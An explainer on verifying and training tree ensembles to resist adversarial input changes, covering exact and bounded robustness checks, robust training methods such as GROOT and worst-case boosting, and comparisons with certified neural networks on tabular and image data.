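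For example, take the input x = (0.40, 0.60) with label +1, a budget of ε = 0.1 and an ensemble of three stumps:

- Stump A gives −0.5 if x₁ < 0.35, and 0.5 otherwise.
- Stump B gives 0.6 if x₁ < 0.45, and −0.2 otherwise.
- Stump C gives 0.05 if x₂ < 0.55, and 0.4 otherwise.

The unaltered input scores 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.5. The attacker can move x₁ anywhere from 0.30 to 0.50, which covers three steps of the staircase.

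| Value of x₁ | Stump A | Stump B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 to just under 0.35 | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 0.35 to just under 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 0.45 to 0.50 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 |

The lowest sum for x₁ is 0.1. The attacker can also lower x₂ to 0.50, where stump C gives 0.05. The worst-case margin is therefore 0.15, and the input is robust.

A cruder method adds up the lowest value an attack can get from each stump: −0.5 − 0.2 + 0.05 = −0.65. This total is negative, so the method can't show that the input is robust. No attack can produce this total, because stump A is at its lowest only when x₁ is below 0.35 and stump B only when x₁ is at least 0.45.

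The exact calculation also gives the smallest change that flips a prediction. As the budget grows, the worst-case margin changes only when another threshold comes within reach, so it is enough to try at most T + 1 budgets, which takes O(T² log T) time. In the example, no budget can flip the prediction because the three stumps add up to at least 0.15 everywhere. The model would accept every input, including those whose correct label is −1.

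Because the calculation treats each feature separately, each can have its own allowance. A lender could set the allowance to zero for date of birth and €4,000 for income. But the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms limit the combined change across all features, so the problem no longer splits up by feature and becomes NP-hard even for stumps.

### Checking the leaves of one tree

A deeper tree can test several features on the way to a leaf, but each leaf still covers a single box. An algorithm can find the worst case for one tree by discarding the leaves whose boxes the perturbed input cannot reach and taking the lowest margin among the rest.

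Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, use the same boxes to find the smallest change that makes a tree misclassify an input. For each feature, the distance from the input to a leaf's box is zero if the value lies in the box's range, and otherwise the gap to the nearest edge. The largest of these distances is the ℓ∞ distance to the leaf. The smallest change is the distance to the nearest leaf that gives the wrong class, and one pass through the tree finds it.

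The lender's tree has three leaves. The applicant who earns €31,500, has debt at 41% of income and would default falls in a leaf that refuses the loan. The low-income leaf is 0.0075 away on the common scale, because income must fall by just over €1,500 out of a range of €200,000, but it also refuses the loan. The leaf that approves the loan is 0.01 away, so this tree by itself is robust for this applicant at any budget up to 0.01.

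### Why several deeper trees are hard

Neither shortcut works for a sum of deeper trees. If a tree tests both income and debt, the attacker can't choose the two features independently. Checking the trees one at a time has the same flaw as the crude method for stumps, since the worst leaves of two trees may have boxes that don't overlap. Trying every combination of leaves is infeasible because 100 trees with 16 leaves each have about 10¹²⁰ combinations.

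Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) proved in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* that the problem is NP-complete. Their proof turns a standard logic problem, 3-SAT, into a tree ensemble. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause.

In the proof, each variable becomes a feature that counts as true when its value is above 0.5, and each clause becomes a small tree that tests the clause's three variables. If there are 100 clauses, the one leaf in each tree where the clause is false holds −100, and every other leaf holds +1. An input that satisfies all the clauses scores +100, while one that fails any clause scores at most 99 − 100 = −1. Determining whether any input gets a positive score therefore solves the logic problem.

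A polynomial-time method for checking the robustness of any tree ensemble would prove that P = NP. But the hardness proof uses specially constructed trees, and ensembles learned from data, such as XGBoost models and random forests, may be much easier to check.

### Turning the trees into a mixed-integer program

Kantchelian and his co-authors also gave a practical way to find the exact answer. They write the search as a mixed-integer linear program, which minimises a linear expression subject to linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. General-purpose solvers exist for such programs.

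The program has a variable p for each test x_k < τ, equal to 1 if the altered input passes the test and 0 if it doesn't. It has a variable l for each leaf, equal to 1 if the altered input ends up there. Under the ℓ∞ norm, one more variable, b, stands for the size of the change. Four kinds of constraint connect them:

- Tests on the same feature must agree with each other. If the thresholds are τ₁ < τ₂ < τ₃, then p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ p₃, because a value below τ₁ is also below τ₂ and τ₃.
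- In each tree, the input reaches exactly one leaf, and that leaf must match the results of the tests above it.
- The values of the chosen leaves must add up to a score with the wrong sign.
- The change to each feature must be no larger than b.

The solver looks for the smallest b that meets all of these conditions.

With the three stumps, the score becomes 0.7 − p_A + 0.8p_B − 0.35p_C, where p_A, p_B and p_C are the results of the tests x₁ < 0.35, x₁ < 0.45 and x₂ < 0.55. The lowest score that satisfies p_A ≤ p_B is 0.15, the exact answer from before. Without that constraint, the solver could set p_A = 1 and p_B = 0 and reach −0.65, the crude answer.

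The program suits tables well because it accepts extra constraints. If a table codes job type as five yes/no columns, exactly one of them must be 1, so exactly four of the five tests "x < 0.5" must be true, which one linear equation can enforce. The program can also give changes to each feature a different weight and minimise the weighted total, which is a simple version of a cost-aware threat model. A formula such as the one for a loan instalment is harder to include, because the program records only which interval each value falls in and would need further variables for the values themselves.

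### Faster bounds on the margin

Exact solutions can take too long, so researchers also compute lower bounds on the worst-case margin. The simplest is the crude method from the stump example, applied to whole trees. For each tree, Andriushchenko and Hein take the lowest margin among the reachable leaves, and then add up the results:

G̃(x, y) = Σ_t min yf_t(x + δ) ≤ G(x, y)

The inequality holds because G̃ is computed as if the attacker could alter the input differently for each tree, whereas a real attacker must submit the same input to all of them. A positive G̃ therefore proves robustness. The calculation visits each leaf at most once, so it is fast even for large ensembles.

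Chen et al. tighten this bound by checking which leaves are compatible. Their method works because boxes that all overlap in pairs also share a common region, which is not always true of other shapes, such as circles. To find out whether one input could reach a given leaf in each of 100 trees, the method therefore only needs to compare the leaves' boxes two at a time.

The property also leads to an exact method that runs in polynomial time when the number of features is fixed. For K trees with n leaves each and d features, the method takes at most O((2Kn)^d) time. With 100 trees, 16 leaves per tree and 20 features, that limit is about 10⁷⁰ steps, so the method is practical only for tables with very few columns.

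For larger problems, the method puts the trees into small groups, such as pairs. Within each group, it lists the combinations of leaves whose boxes overlap and treats each combination as a single leaf whose value is the sum of its leaves' values. It then adds the worst values from all the groups to get a bound. Merging the groups into larger ones tightens the bound, and when only one group remains the answer is exact. The user can stop at any stage and still have a valid bound.

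In the stump example, putting A and B in one group removes the impossible combination of −0.5 and −0.2. The worst value for the pair is 0.1, and adding 0.05 for C gives the exact answer, 0.15. Grouping A with C instead gives −0.45 for the pair and −0.2 for B, so the total is −0.65 again. A and C test different features, so their worst cases can occur together and grouping them doesn't improve the result.

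The table compares the two approaches on ordinary gradient-boosted trees. The exact distance is the size of the smallest adversarial change, averaged over test inputs, and the grouped bound is a distance within which there is provably no adversarial change. All features run from 0 to 1, and the times are averages per input.

| Dataset | Exact distance | Time | Grouped bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
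| Breast cancer | 0.210 | 0.012 s | 0.208 | 0.001 s |
| Diabetes | 0.049 | 0.061 s | 0.042 | 0.018 s |
| Forest cover | 0.028 | 355 s | 0.022 | 3.4 s |
| Particle physics | 0.0028 | 68 min | 0.0022 | 1.3 s |

On the two small medical datasets, there is little reason to use a bound instead of the exact distance. On the particle-physics data, checking 10,000 inputs one after another would take about 470 days with the exact program and under four hours with the grouped bound, which is still 79% of the exact distance. Chen and colleagues also let the program's whole-number variables take fractional values, a common way to speed up such problems. On the same data, this took 50 minutes per input and gave a bound of only about an eighth of the exact distance.

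The grouped bound works for any box around the input, not just a cube, so an evaluator can give each column its own range, hold some columns fixed and let others move in one direction only. The bound handles mutability without any change to the algorithm, but it doesn't enforce formulas that link columns.

### Reusing earlier searches

Estimating robust accuracy means searching for an adversarial example for every test input, and the successful attacks on one model tend to change the same few features. In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) generated 10,000 adversarial examples for each of two datasets and found that fewer than 10% of the features were changed in more than 5% of the examples.

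Their method identifies these features from the first few searches and holds all the others fixed. It can then remove every branch the input can no longer reach, leaving a smaller ensemble to search. They tested this with the mixed-integer program and with Veritas, a faster tool that builds up a set of compatible leaves one tree at a time. Searches ran 7.7 times faster on average and up to 35 times faster.

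Any adversarial example found this way also fools the full ensemble. If the search finds none, one that changes a fixed feature might still exist, so the method then runs the full search. The shortcut therefore helps most with fragile models, since nearly every input to a very robust model would still need the full search.

### Training on altered rows

The most direct way to make an ensemble more robust is adversarial training, which trains the model on altered inputs with their correct labels. Kantchelian and colleagues adapted this to boosting. Before adding each tree, their method copies every training row, alters the copy so that the current ensemble does as badly as possible on it, and adds it to the original data. The next tree then has to correct the ensemble's errors on both the original and altered rows.

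Training an ensemble of 1,000 trees this way requires 1,000 fresh sets of altered rows, so the attack that generates them must be fast. It changes one feature at a time, always choosing the change that hurts the model's score most. A single walk through each tree finds every leaf the input could reach if one feature changed, so the attack doesn't have to rerun the whole ensemble for each candidate value. Training a model to tell handwritten 2s from 6s used more than 11 million altered images in total, but never more than 24,000 at a time.

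The result of adversarial training depends heavily on the threat model. Kantchelian's attack could change 28 of the 784 pixels by any amount. The model trained against it resisted such changes well, but was easier to fool than the original when small changes were spread over many pixels. Andriushchenko and Hein object more generally that attacks give only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so training against them can reduce that bound while the true worst case stays high.

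Calzavara, Lucchese and Tolomei (2019), in *Adversarial Training of Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*, avoid this problem by listing everything the attacker could do. Tree thresholds come from the values in the training data, so one representative of each interval between them is enough. The training algorithm then minimises a smooth stand-in for the largest loss among a row's altered versions:

log(e^ℓ₁ + e^ℓ₂ + … + e^ℓₙ)

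where ℓ₁ to ℓₙ are the losses of the n versions. Losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0 give about 2.3, slightly above the true maximum of 2.0. The formula never falls below the maximum, and unlike the maximum it has a slope everywhere, which gradient boosting needs.

This approach also allows a more realistic attacker. For US census data, the rules included "add four hours to the working week at a cost of 4, up to eight hours in total", along with rules for changing occupation, education and marital status. Such rules easily handle categories and costs, which an ℓ∞ budget handles badly. The drawback is that the list can get very long. If an attacker has three options for each of ten features, every training row has 59,049 versions.

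### Choosing splits that survive an attack

Another group of methods does not alter the training rows but changes how a tree's splits are chosen. These methods pick the threshold that best separates the labels after an attacker has moved nearby rows to whichever side does the most damage, whereas ordinary training uses the rows as recorded.

Suppose that three borrowers with debts at 10%, 20% and 38% of income repaid their loans, and three with debts at 42%, 60% and 70% defaulted. An attacker can change each ratio by up to five percentage points. A split at 40% makes no errors on the recorded data, but it makes two under attack because the attacker can move the borrowers at 38% and 42% across it. A split at 29% always misclassifies the borrower at 38%, but no borrower is close enough to be moved across it, so it makes only one error under attack. A tree trained for robustness would therefore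 split at 29% instead of the 40% that an ordinary tree would use.

Every row near the threshold could end up on either side of it, so 30 such rows give about a billion possibilities for a single candidate split. *Robust Decision Trees against Adversarial Examples* (2019) introduces a method for boosted trees that checks only four cases: no row moves, all the nearby rows go left, all go right, or all switch sides. The split's score is the worst of the four. This takes little more computation than ordinary training, but as Andriushchenko and Hein point out, the four cases are not guaranteed to include the true worst one.

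GROOT (Vos and Verwer, 2021) instead uses a formula to find the worst case. It scores a split by its Gini impurity, a standard measure of how mixed the labels are on each side. The formula gives the highest impurity the attacker can cause, using only counts of the labels on the left, on the right and near the threshold. Once those counts are known, the computation needed to score a candidate split doesn't grow with the number of rows.

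TREANT, which Calzavara, Lucchese and others published in 2020, describes the attacker with rules and costs like those for the census data. It chooses each split jointly with the predicted values on either side, to minimise the loss under attack. It also adds constraints so that further splits can't give the attacker a more damaging option. TREANT has to solve a numerical optimisation problem for each candidate split, so it trains much more slowly than GROOT.

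### Boosting on the worst-case loss

Robust splits protect one tree at a time, but an attacker has to change the prediction of the whole ensemble, which depends on the sum of the trees' outputs. Andriushchenko and Hein therefore train boosted trees with the ordinary loss, but replace each row's margin with the ensemble's worst-case margin for that row.

If the input (0.40, 0.60) in the three-stump example were a training row, ordinary boosting with the exponential loss would give it a weight of e^−1.5, or 0.22, because the model classifies it correctly with a margin of 1.5. Robust boosting uses the worst-case margin, which is only 0.15, so it would give the row a weight of e^−0.15, or 0.86. This higher weight makes the next stump more likely to strengthen the prediction near the row, even though the model already gets it right.

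To add a stump, the algorithm tries each feature and a set of thresholds at x − ε and x + ε, just outside the range within which each row's value x can be changed. If a row can cross the threshold, the algorithm works out which side is worse for that row, counting the earlier stumps on the same feature. For each threshold, the total loss is convex in the stump's two values, so a simple search finds the best pair. Each new stump is therefore the best available one for the true worst-case loss. With n training rows and T stumps so far, this takes O(n²T log T) time per feature.

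For deeper trees, the exact worst-case margin takes too long to compute at every step, so the algorithm uses the tree-by-tree bound instead. It minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss, and each new tree is guaranteed to lower that bound on the training data, though some of its splits may have to be removed first. The bound can overstate the loss on individual rows. In the example, the input is already robust, but the bound would give it a weight of e^0.65, or 1.92, more than twice the exact figure.

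Training on the bound produces ensembles for which the bound is nearly exact, so its looseness does little harm in practice. On a dataset of RNA sequences, ordinary boosted trees had an exact robust test error of 37.6%, compared with a bound of 47.1%. For the robust trees, the exact error was 21.3% and the bound was 21.4%. For stumps, training on the bound also took about a quarter as long as training on the exact loss.

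The method's main drawback is its training time, which grows with the square of the number of rows, n, while XGBoost's grows as n log n. For 10,000 rows, n² is about 750 times as large as n log n, and the ratio grows with the number of rows. The method also assumes continuous features and an ℓ∞ budget. A table with many categorical features would need a different description of the attacker, closer to the rules in TREANT.

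### Ensembles built to be easy to check

Verification is hard because changing one feature can affect several trees at once, helping the attacker in one and hurting in another. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem with large-spread ensembles, in which any two thresholds on the same feature in different trees are more than 2ε apart. An attacker can move a value by at most ε in either direction, so the change cannot cross thresholds in two different trees.

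The three stumps break this rule because A's and B's thresholds on x₁ are only 0.10 apart, and ε = 0.1 requires a gap of more than 0.20. If B's threshold moved from 0.45 to 0.56, the attacker could no longer reach it from x₁ = 0.40. The stump-by-stump total would then be −0.5 + 0.6 + 0.05 = 0.15, which is also the exact answer.

The 2023 method covers ensembles in which each tree casts one vote. For every tree, the verifier finds the smallest change that flips its vote. Attacks on different trees use different features, so the attacker can combine them freely. To defeat 25 trees, the attacker needs 13 wrong votes and would choose the 13 trees that require the smallest changes. The verifier therefore sorts the trees by the size of this change to determine whether an attack can succeed. This works under any ℓp norm and takes O(N + m log m) time for m trees with N nodes in total.

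Boosted trees add scores instead of counting votes, and *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) shows that how hard they are to verify therefore depends on the norm. Under ℓ∞, the attacker can pick the most damaging reachable leaf in every tree, so the tree-by-tree bound is exact and takes time proportional to the number of nodes. Under the other norms, the attacker must divide a shared budget among the trees. Suppose the budget is 10 and three trees offer attacks that use 6, 5 and 5 units of it and lower the score by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4. Taking the most damaging attack first leaves too little for either of the others, while the two smaller attacks together lower the score by 0.8. With many trees, this becomes the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. The researchers prove that verification remains NP-hard under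 these norms, although a standard method for knapsack problems works well when the budget is a small whole number.

Such ensembles need special training algorithms. Calzavara's team found that in ordinary random forests on their datasets, every pair of trees broke the spacing rule, because the trees reused the same thresholds on the same important features. The 2023 algorithm trains more trees than it needs, adds them one at a time and moves conflicting thresholds apart by random amounts until the rule holds. If this fails, it discards the tree. For boosted trees, the 2024 algorithm modifies LightGBM so that once a tree has used a threshold, later trees can't use a different threshold too close to it.

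The rule limits how many trees in an ensemble can use each feature. With ε = 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, at most five trees can split on the same feature. A lender's table with 20 features could support at most 100 trees, or 25 if each tree used four different features. Images have hundreds of features, as do the web-spam and malware datasets in the 2023 experiments, so they allow many more trees. A smaller ε also allows more trees. At ε = 0.02, up to 25 can split on the same feature. But fast checking is guaranteed only up to the ε chosen in training, so a lender who later wanted to test a larger ε would have to use the slower methods or retrain the ensemble.

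### Sensitivity across the whole input space

All the methods so far start from a particular record, so a model could be robust on every record in the test set and still treat some other applicants badly. Testing for global sensitivity means checking whether any two possible inputs differ only in certain chosen features but get very different scores. If the chosen feature is sex or ethnicity, such a pair is evidence of unfair treatment. The test makes less sense for features that ought to matter, since a useful credit model must respond to income for at least some applicants.

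Finding such a pair is also NP-hard, and the search covers the entire input space instead of a small cube. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier tools. One translates the trees into constraints on yes/no variables, and the other uses a mixed-integer program that favours pairs resembling real data. Both stop after finding one pair, which shows that a problem exists but not how common it is. The pair might also describe two people who will never apply.

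Naik and colleagues instead count the boxes in which the problem occurs. A box is sensitive if changing only the chosen features, and crossing at most d thresholds, can lead to a box whose score differs by more than a set gap. The three-stump example has three intervals for x₁ and two for x₂, which make six boxes. Moving x₁ across the threshold at 0.35 changes the score by 1.0, and moving it across the one at 0.45 changes the score by 0.8. If x₁ is the chosen feature, d is 1 and the gap is 0.9, only the crossing at 0.35 changes the score enough, so the four boxes with x₁ below 0.45 are sensitive.

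Counting is usually much harder than finding a single example. The tool XCount divides the problem by the possible values of the chosen features. For each pair of values, it removes the branches that can no longer apply and builds a compact diagram of all the boxes where the gap is too large. The same box can appear in several diagrams, so adding up the counts would overstate the total. XCount instead keeps a random sample of the boxes found so far, removes duplicates as it goes, and estimates the total from the sample. The user sets the accuracy, and in the experiments the estimate had at least a 90% chance of being within 10% of the true count.

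The researchers tested XCount on 3,194 problems from ten datasets, using ensembles of 10 to 100 trees that were three to six levels deep. With half an hour and 4 GB of memory for each problem, XCount solved 1,552, just under half. The best general-purpose counting program solved 721. Many ensembles in commercial use have several hundred trees, so a bank could not yet rely on XCount to produce an answer for its own model.

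Naik and colleagues suggest that a regulator might require a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1% of the input space. The share of boxes that are sensitive would be an awkward measure for such a rule. In the stump example, two-thirds of the boxes are sensitive, but they cover only 45% of the area when both features run from 0 to 1. If most applicants had x₁ above 0.45, the share of people affected would be even smaller. Retraining the model with more thresholds would also change the number of boxes, even if its decisions stayed almost the same. A regulator concerned about applicants would need to weight each box by the number of people likely to fall in it.

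## What have experiments with robust trees found on tables and on images?

The robustness these training methods add depends on the data and the budget. Andriushchenko and Hein tested their robust boosting on eight image datasets and three tables. Breast-cancer has tumour measurements from 683 patients, diabetes has health records from 768 patients, and cod-rna describes about 331,000 RNA sequences. None of the tables has more than ten features.

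### Robust boosting on three tables

Andriushchenko and Hein compared their worst-case boosting with ordinary boosting and two other defences. One was adversarial training on altered rows found by a quick random search. The other was the method from *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019), which checks four cases for each split. Each cell in the table gives the clean test error, then the exact robust test error. All the trees are at most four levels deep.

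| Training method | Breast-cancer, ε = 0.3 | Diabetes, ε = 0.05 | Cod-rna, ε = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boosting | 0.7% / 81.0% | 22.7% / 55.2% | 3.4% / 41.6% |
| Adversarial training | 0.0% / 27.0% | 26.6% / 46.8% | 10.9% / 24.8% |
| Four-case splits | 0.7% / 13.1% | 22.1% / 40.3% | 10.2% / 24.2% |
| Worst-case boosting | 0.7% / 6.6% | 27.3% / 35.7% | 6.9% / 21.3% |

The paper's main results give the robust error of ordinary trees on cod-rna as 37.6%, but its appendix lists that figure as the result of an attack and gives the exact error as 41.6%.

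Worst-case boosting had the lowest robust error on all three tables. Its clean error was no higher than that of ordinary boosting on breast-cancer, but it was 3.5 percentage points higher on cod-rna and 4.6 points higher on diabetes.

The two medical test sets are small. On breast-cancer, the fall from 81.0% to 6.6% means an attacker could get 9 of 137 patients misclassified instead of 111. On diabetes, the lead over four-case splits is 7 patients out of 154.

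The diabetes result is also no better than giving every patient the same answer. Of the 768 patients, 268 have diabetes, so a model that always answers "no diabetes" is wrong about 35% of the time, with or without an attack. Much smaller models did better than the boosted trees. A single stump trained on the exact worst-case loss had a robust error of 31.8%, and three stumps trained with the four-case method had 30.5%, the paper's lowest for diabetes.

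The budgets don't describe any particular attacker. Andriushchenko and Hein took ε = 0.3 for breast-cancer from the earlier paper. For the other two tables they chose smaller values than that paper did, so that robust models could keep a clean error close to that of ordinary models.

It is hard to say who the attacker would be. Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues point out in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (2023) that patients have no reason to fool a cancer classifier and could hardly alter features that come from images taken by doctors. Vos and Verwer tested GROOT on similar public datasets, and acknowledge in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2020) that nobody intended them for research on attacks. The results make more sense as protection against measurement error, which Andriushchenko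 and Hein also give as a reason for robust boosting. Even then, ε = 0.3 is extreme, since it allows every measurement to be wrong by almost a third of its range at once.

### Trees against convolutional networks

Andriushchenko and Hein compared their robust trees with neural networks on images because, in the literature on robust networks, "there are no established tabular datasets to compare to". They used published results for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image.

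The trees used individual pixels as features. They could be up to 30 levels deep on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (a set of clothing pictures in the same format), and four levels deep on CIFAR-10. Each class had its own ensemble, trained to tell that class from the others. The training data also included copies of the images shifted by one pixel.

The table names each network after the first author of its paper. A range runs from the error an attack found to the proven upper bound.

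| Dataset | Model | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Wong | 13.52% | 26.16–26.92% |
| | Xiao | 2.67% | 7.95–19.32% |
| | Robust trees | 2.68% | 12.46% |
| | Gowal | 1.66% | 6.12–8.05% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.1 | Wong | 21.73% | 31.63–34.53% |
| | Croce | 14.50% | 26.60–30.70% |
| | Robust trees | 14.15% | 23.17% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Xiao | 59.55% | 73.22–79.73% |
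| | Wong | 71.33% | at most 78.22% |
| | Robust trees | 58.46% | 74.69% |
| | Dvijotham | 59.38% | 67.68–70.79% |
| | Gowal | 50.51% | 65.23–67.96% |

Andriushchenko and Hein rank the models by upper bound on error, and by that measure the trees beat Xiao's networks on both datasets where the two were compared. But the ranges for the true error overlap, so either could be more robust. Xiao's MNIST network, for example, could have a true error of 8%, well below the trees' 12.46%. Where the ranges don't overlap, the trees are more robust than Wong's network on MNIST and than both networks on Fashion-MNIST, but less robust than Gowal's networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and Dvijotham's on CIFAR-10. The Fashion-MNIST comparison doesn't include Gowal's method, the strongest of the five.

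Each result for the trees is a single figure rather than a range because an exact solver removed the uncertainty, which took 5.5 days on MNIST. The fast tree-by-tree bound took 4.6 seconds and gave 15.8%. Comparing the trees with networks is legitimate because an exact figure is a valid upper bound, but exact verification favors the trees over a network with a loose bound.

Another weakness of copying results from papers is that the figures reflect how carefully someone tuned a method as well as how good the method is. For example, the MNIST figures for Wong's method in the table come from Gowal's paper, because Gowal's team ran Wong's code and got much better results than Wong's team had published.

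Andriushchenko and Hein also left randomized smoothing out of the comparison because it was competitive only at small ℓ∞ budgets. This method classifies many noisy copies of an image, takes a majority vote and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) also describes it as most effective under the ℓ2 norm, so including it would probably not have changed the ranking at these budgets.

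A bigger problem is that few people would choose trees that split on raw pixels for an image task, as Andriushchenko and Hein say. On one pair of traffic signs, ordinary boosted trees misclassified less than 1% of the test images while using only a few pixels. Moving the signs by several pixels would ruin their accuracy. The ℓ∞ budget doesn't cover such a shift, so a certificate for these trees doesn't rule out the errors it would cause.

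Andriushchenko and Hein conclude that certified training constrained networks so heavily at large perturbation budgets that trees splitting on one pixel at a time could perform comparably. Their results support that conclusion for the networks of the time. The comparison includes no network trained on a table, so it doesn't show that trees would outperform networks on tabular data. Trees might have an advantage there, because networks lose the benefit of convolution.

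### How far certified networks have moved since

Gowal's networks used interval bound propagation, which passes a lower and an upper limit for every pixel through the network to get limits on the final scores. Training then penalises the worst scores within those limits. More recent methods, such as AD-CERT, combine this penalty with adversarial training. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduces AD-CERT and compares earlier methods. The table converts the paper's certified accuracies to upper bounds on robust error.

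| Model | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust trees, 2019 | 12.46% | 74.69% |
| Gowal's networks, as cited in 2019 | 8.05% | 67.96% |
| Interval bound propagation, retuned | 6.20% | 64.72% |
| SortNet, 2022 | 6.60% | 59.61% |
| AD-CERT, 2026 | 6.02% | 64.16% |

The best network's lead over the 2019 trees has grown from 4.4 to 6.4 percentage points on MNIST and from 6.7 to 15.1 points on CIFAR-10. Much of the networks' progress came from tuning the old method better. The retuned figures come from *CTBENCH* (2024), which retrained the main certified methods under equal conditions and found that the claimed advantages of recent algorithms shrank considerably once the older baselines were properly tuned. The trees in this comparison were not retuned, so some of the gap may also be due to tuning.

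*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) describes SortNet, a different kind of network whose design explains its lead on CIFAR-10. No output score can change by more than the largest change to any pixel. If the correct class outscores every other class by more than 2ε, no change of at most ε per pixel can change the prediction. At ε = 8/255, a margin of 0.063 is enough. Proving that an image is robust therefore takes only one ordinary prediction.

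Most networks have a large gap between their accuracy under attack and the accuracy anyone can prove. Melis and colleagues adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network that classified 42% of images correctly under AutoAttack. They gave a verifier 1,000 seconds for each of the first ten images, and it could not certify any of them. The robust boosted trees of 2019 have almost no gap. On the eight two-class datasets, the error found by a simple attack was within 0.3 percentage points of the exact robust error.

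### Choosing ε from the data

Later work on trees used tables again. In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) tested eight training methods on six datasets, including credit applications, census records, malware and card fraud. They limited the larger datasets to 10,000 rows.

Earlier researchers had chosen ε for each dataset more or less arbitrarily. Gerlach and colleagues instead used an algorithm to find the ε at which an attack succeeds on about 10% of the rows that an ordinary random forest classifies correctly. The algorithm starts with a trial ε, uses an exact solver to find the rows whose predictions an attack could flip, and adjusts ε until the success rate is close to 10%.

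On the larger or more complex datasets, forests with deeper trees tended to reach the target at a smaller ε. The number of trees made little difference, so the search could use a tenth as many and run between ten and more than a thousand times faster.

The resulting budgets range from 0.06 for the German credit data to 0.00015 for card fraud, a 400-fold difference. If a column ran up to €10,000 before it was scaled from 0 to 1, a change of 0.00015 is €1.50, and a fraudster can change an amount by much more. The algorithm makes the tests similarly hard for one kind of model, but its budgets reflect how fragile the forest is rather than what an attacker can do.

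Even the 10% target did not carry over to the main experiment's forests, which had newly tuned settings. The table gives their clean accuracy and the robust accuracy of four methods, each as a median of up to seven runs.

| Dataset | Ordinary forest, clean | Ordinary forest | GROOT forest | Four-case forest | Worst-case boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 97% | 86% | 86% | 88% | 83% |
| Ionosphere (radar signals) | 92% | 83% | 92% | 88% | 90% |
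| German credit | 73% | 70% | 69% | 71% | 72% |
| Adult (US census) | 85% | 84% | 84% | 85% | 85% |
| Malware | 58% | 41% | 58% | 57% | 60% |
| Card fraud | 77% | 10% | 76% | 73% | 78% |

Among the rows that the ordinary forest had classified correctly, the attack succeeded on about 1% in the census data and 87% in the fraud data. An ε calibrated on one forest can therefore be far too weak or far too strong for another forest trained on the same data.

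Gerlach and colleagues found that GROOT and worst-case boosting produced the most robust models overall, followed by four-case forests and TREANT. They recommend GROOT and four-case forests, which train much faster. On the fraud data, worst-case boosting took 47 minutes to train and GROOT took 2.5 seconds, and their robust accuracy differed by two points. TREANT took between 9 and 48 minutes on the three smallest datasets and didn't finish within the two-day limit on the others.

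On half the datasets, robust training barely helped. The researchers tuned the settings of every model, including ordinary forests, for both robust and clean accuracy, and this was enough to make ordinary forests competitive on the wine, credit and census data. The credit figures have the same problem as the diabetes result. The most robust model reached 72% accuracy, but approving everyone gives 70%, which no attack can reduce, because 700 of the 1,000 applicants are good risks.

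### Training time and checking time

Anyone who tunes a model for robustness has to check the robustness of every candidate, so a method that trains quickly can still be slow to use. Gerlach and colleagues measured training and checking times and found no correlation between them. GROOT and four-case forests took 10 to 100 times as long to check as to train. Worst-case boosting took about a tenth as long to check as to train, and TREANT took as little as a thousandth as long on the radar data. In most cases the faster checking did not make up for the slower training.

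Boosted ensembles were generally about ten times faster to check than forests. It is unclear how much of this difference comes from the training method, because tuning gave each method a different number of trees and a different depth, and both strongly affect checking time.

The methods might also rank differently if tuning used a checker suited to each kind of model. Gerlach and colleagues used the same general mixed-integer program for every model, but they describe worst-case boosting as boosted stumps, for which a much faster exact method exists. In the 2019 experiments, that method was 45 to 5,655 times as fast as a general solver. On cod-rna, it checked all 271,617 test rows in 69 milliseconds, while the solver took six and a half minutes.

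All these tests treat categories as numbers. Gerlach and colleagues gave each category a code, such as 1 for "employed", 2 for "student" and 3 for "retired". This puts "employed" closer to "student" than to "retired", and they acknowledge that it distorts the distances. The distortion matters most in fraud detection, where many of the features an attacker can change are categories, such as email provider or device type.

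### Borrowing robustness from a neural network

Kireev and colleagues use a neural network to learn which categories an attacker can easily swap, and then pass this information to ordinary trees. The network represents each category by an embedding, a list of numbers that it adjusts during training. In a fraud detector, for example, each email provider has its own embedding. The method has three steps:

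1. Train the network by alternating between two kinds of update. The embeddings learn from records altered within the attacker's budget, and the rest of the network learns from unaltered records.
2. Merge embeddings that are close together, replacing each group with its average.
3. Train trees in the usual way on the merged embeddings.

The cost-aware threat model prices the attacker's changes in dollars. A Yahoo address costs $0.12 from an online shop, an address from one internet provider costs $50 because it requires a subscription, and a stolen Visa card costs $20. The attack uses gradient descent to find altered records, so it temporarily allows mixtures of categories. A record might be 70% Gmail and 30% Yahoo, at 30% of the cost of switching to Yahoo completely.

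The merging step is essential because a tree can split between two embeddings however close they are. Once two providers share an embedding, no tree can separate them, so switching between them has no effect. On bank-account applications, boosted stumps had a robust accuracy of 48.3% with unmerged embeddings and 70.9% at the best merging level. Too much merging discards useful information, and at the next level tested, both clean and robust accuracy fell by more than three percentage points. Merging random embeddings did not help.

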